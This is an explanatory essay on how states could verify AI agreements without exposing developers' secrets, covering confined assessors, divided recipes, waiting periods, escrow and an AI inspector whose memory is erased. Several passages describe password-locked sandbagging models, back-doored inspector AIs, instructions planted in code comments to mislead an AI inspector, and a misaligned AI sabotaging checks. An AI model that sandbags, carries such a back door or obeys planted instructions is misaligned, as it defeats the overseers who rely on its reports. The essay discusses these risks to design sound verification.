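A fixed program can check only for what its designers anticipated. Harack and colleagues give the example of a developer that trains a model to perform badly unless a question contains a password. The model looks harmless in every test, and finding the password may take someone who reads the code suspiciously. The researchers would reserve human assessors for cases like this and for those where an automated check has found a problem.

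The assessors would work inside the neutral data centre and see only the pieces that the developer agreed to show them. For each judgement they would send out a single bit, compliant or not. Harack and colleagues mention raising a flag that both sides can see from far outside the building as one way to send it.

Keeping assessors inside the facility and allowing them only to raise a flag protects artifacts very well, because they can't send out a weight file. It protects ideas only until the assessors leave, so the rules about what they may do afterwards matter as much as the confinement.

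The strictest rule would confine assessors to live and work without outside contact for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable except in rare emergencies. Scher and Thiergart suggest a milder rule for inspectors who need temporary access to code. They would live on site, with limits for a time on communication with their home country. If AI progresses quickly, what they know could be obsolete within months or a couple of years.

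### Dividing a recipe and summarising it

A developer can limit how much each inspector learns instead of restricting where inspectors go. It could divide a recipe into five parts, including the architecture, the optimizer and the data mix, and show each part to a different inspector.

If each inspector has an independent 10 percent chance of leaking what they saw, showing one inspector the whole recipe carries a 10 percent chance of losing all of it. Dividing the recipe into five parts and showing each to a different inspector cuts that chance to one in 100,000, but raises the chance of losing at least one part to 41 percent. The developer loses half a part on average either way, so dividing the recipe helps only if the parts are worth much more together than separately. That may be true of a finely balanced training system, but a trick such as DeepSeek's fix for loss spikes is valuable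 by itself.

Dividing access among inspectors also makes cheating harder to find. Detecting a hidden password might require comparing the code with the training data, and no inspector would be allowed to see both.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate a related method with an imaginary company. Its training team, code-named ALPINE, has a recipe that saves a lot of computing. Dr. Chen, on the data team, code-named SUMMIT, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the training data. Without precautions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At the third security level, someone cleared for ALPINE writes a sanitised summary that answers the question without revealing the techniques, and the company logs the transfer. At the fourth, two people must approve the summary, and it carries a hidden mark that identifies the recipient.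 At the fifth, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works on ALPINE, and the summary is carried between buildings on a storage device while two people watch.

An inspector could use such a summary too, but would have much less reason to believe it, because a developer that has broken a rule wants the inspector to fail, while Dr. Chen's colleagues want the data team to succeed. An assessor in the closed facility or a program in a protected chip would have to compare the summary with the code that the developer committed to. The hidden mark also protects only the document, and is lost if an inspector retells the summary in their own words.

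### Neutral nationals and waiting periods

Harack and colleagues suggest that assessors from neutral states might be allowed to see more than the verifier's own people. A neutral assessor's government is not racing the developer's government, but the assessor can still take a job with a rival developer. The best specialists from small countries often already work for American or Chinese companies, so requiring neutrality would shrink an already small pool of qualified people.

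A waiting period deals with later jobs directly. Harack and colleagues suggest that former assessors could be barred for some years from working for any state or major AI company. The head-start calculation gives a rough idea of how long this should last. If an idea gives an average head start of h months, the chance that it is still an advantage after a wait of t months is e<sup>−t/h</sup>:

| Average head start | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
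|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 months | 10% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 7.2 months | 43% | 19% | 4% |
| 18 months | 72% | 51% | 26% |

A two-year wait before former inspectors can work for a rival would be enough to protect most ideas, though not a subtle method that rivals are unlikely to find. The wait mainly prevents rivals from offering an inspector a salary for the knowledge, but the inspector could still tell a friend.

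Andersson Sundén and colleagues give a salary range for senior AI engineers that starts at $500,000 a year. Even at that salary, an engineer who gave up two years of pay would lose $1 million, or about eight to twelve years of an inspector's pay. Few good engineers would accept that without compensation.

States could afford to pay former inspectors during the waiting period. An AI inspectorate with 100 inspectors and a seven-year limit on service, like the chemical weapons inspectorate, would lose about 14 people a year, so about 29 would be waiting at any time. Paying each of them $500,000 a year would cost about $14 million in total. At $3 million each, the top of the range, the annual cost would be $86 million, roughly what one leading model cost to train in 2023.

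The seven-year limit also sends people back to industry just when they have become good at the job. Harack and colleagues suggest letting assessors see the most sensitive material early and moving them to less sensitive work later. Someone who read secret code for five years and then counted chips for two would have served a waiting period before leaving. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the cycle of change in AI capabilities at 6 to 24 months, so that person's knowledge would be out of date by then, which protects the developer but also makes the person less useful as an inspector.

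### An AI inspector that forgets

An AI inspector might be able to exercise judgement as a person does, without retaining what it saw. Scher and Thiergart propose that states jointly build an "Evaluations Bot", which would test their models in a data centre both sides trust and report only non-sensitive results. It could run repeated experiments and retrain a model to look for hidden abilities. Developers would be very reluctant to give a foreign official the access to model weights that this work requires.

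Running a language model doesn't change its weights, so what it reads during an inspection is held only in the machine's temporary memory. Once the operators erase that memory, the next inspection starts again from the original file. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) makes this one of the conditions for using a model as a go-between, along with strict limits on its output, such as permitting only the words "first" or "second". An idea can't be removed from a human inspector's memory, but when an AI reads it, the idea becomes an artifact again, stored as data that guards and encryption can contain.

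Both sides would first have to trust the AI. Whoever trained it could have taught it to approve anything that contains a secret phrase, or to leak information through its choice of answers. Scher and Thiergart think a joint design process could give both states confidence that it has no such back door. The AI would also have to withstand manipulation by the developer being inspected, which could plant instructions in its code comments telling the AI that everything is in order. An AI capable enough to understand unfamiliar training methods might also be misaligned, with goals its makers did not intend, and Scher and Thiergart warn that such a system might sabotage its checks. The AI's competence is probably less of an obstacle than when they wrote in 2024, since coding agents can now rebuild some published methods from a description.

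The AI's isolation has to be as reliable as the erasure of its memory. A copy made before the erasure would be a permanent record of everything the AI had read. A developer that controlled the machine could watch the AI at work and learn the verifier's secret tests. The neutral data centre is again the obvious place to run the AI, and the operators could destroy the memory chips afterwards if nobody trusted the erasure.

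Duddu and He have built a prototype of part of this. They run a language model in a trusted execution environment, but they found that the protected chip alone doesn't stop the model from revealing secrets in its answers. So they also train the model to resist questions designed to extract its private input, and a second program rephrases any answer that still reveals something. This lowered performance on other tasks by less than six percentage points. Their system protects specific details in a text, such as a name or an address. A training idea is harder to filter out, because a truthful answer to "Would this method work with less data?" can reveal it without quoting any code.

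If the AI may only report a yes or a no, it can't explain an accusation. Suppose it wrongly accuses compliant developers in 1 percent of inspections. Those developers could not find out why they were accused, so the matter would have to go to human assessors, who would remember what they read.

### Registries and delayed disclosure

The other way to protect an idea is to disclose it only once it no longer matters much. Harack and colleagues propose a registry that could hold little more than a hash of each algorithm's code and the name of its owner. The developer's own regulator would read the full code and publicly declare whether the code complied. If other states later found a violation, both the developer and the regulator would lose credibility.

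An escrow adds a deadline for disclosure. The agreement would require the developer to publish a registered algorithm after a few years, or once openly available models had caught up. The registry holds a commitment to the algorithm, so the developer can't publish a harmless substitute. Harack and colleagues also suggest releasing an algorithm in stages, first to a few assessors, then to selected officials, then through public access to a small model trained with it, and finally to everyone.

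An idea with an average head start of 7.2 months has less than a 1 percent chance of still being an advantage after three years. With an average of 18 months, the chance is about 14 percent, so the most durable ideas would need a longer delay. Harack and colleagues would instead shorten the delay for the largest models, and might require publication before training ends. States worry most about these models, but the developers of these models probably also have the most valuable secrets.

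With an escrow, the verifier may discover a violation years late. The prospect of exposure may deter a company that expects to still be in business by then, but it does much less to deter a state that thinks a forbidden model would give it a decisive lead within months. Such a state could also avoid disclosure by leaving the agreement before the disclosure date, unless somebody else holds a readable copy of the code. That copy would then need the same protection as any other artifact.

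Publication is unsuitable for some algorithms. If the agreement restricts a method because it makes dangerous models cheap to build, publishing it after three years would make it available to everyone, including states that never signed. The escrow would instead have to release the method only to a small group of experts, who would need waiting periods of their own because they would then know it.
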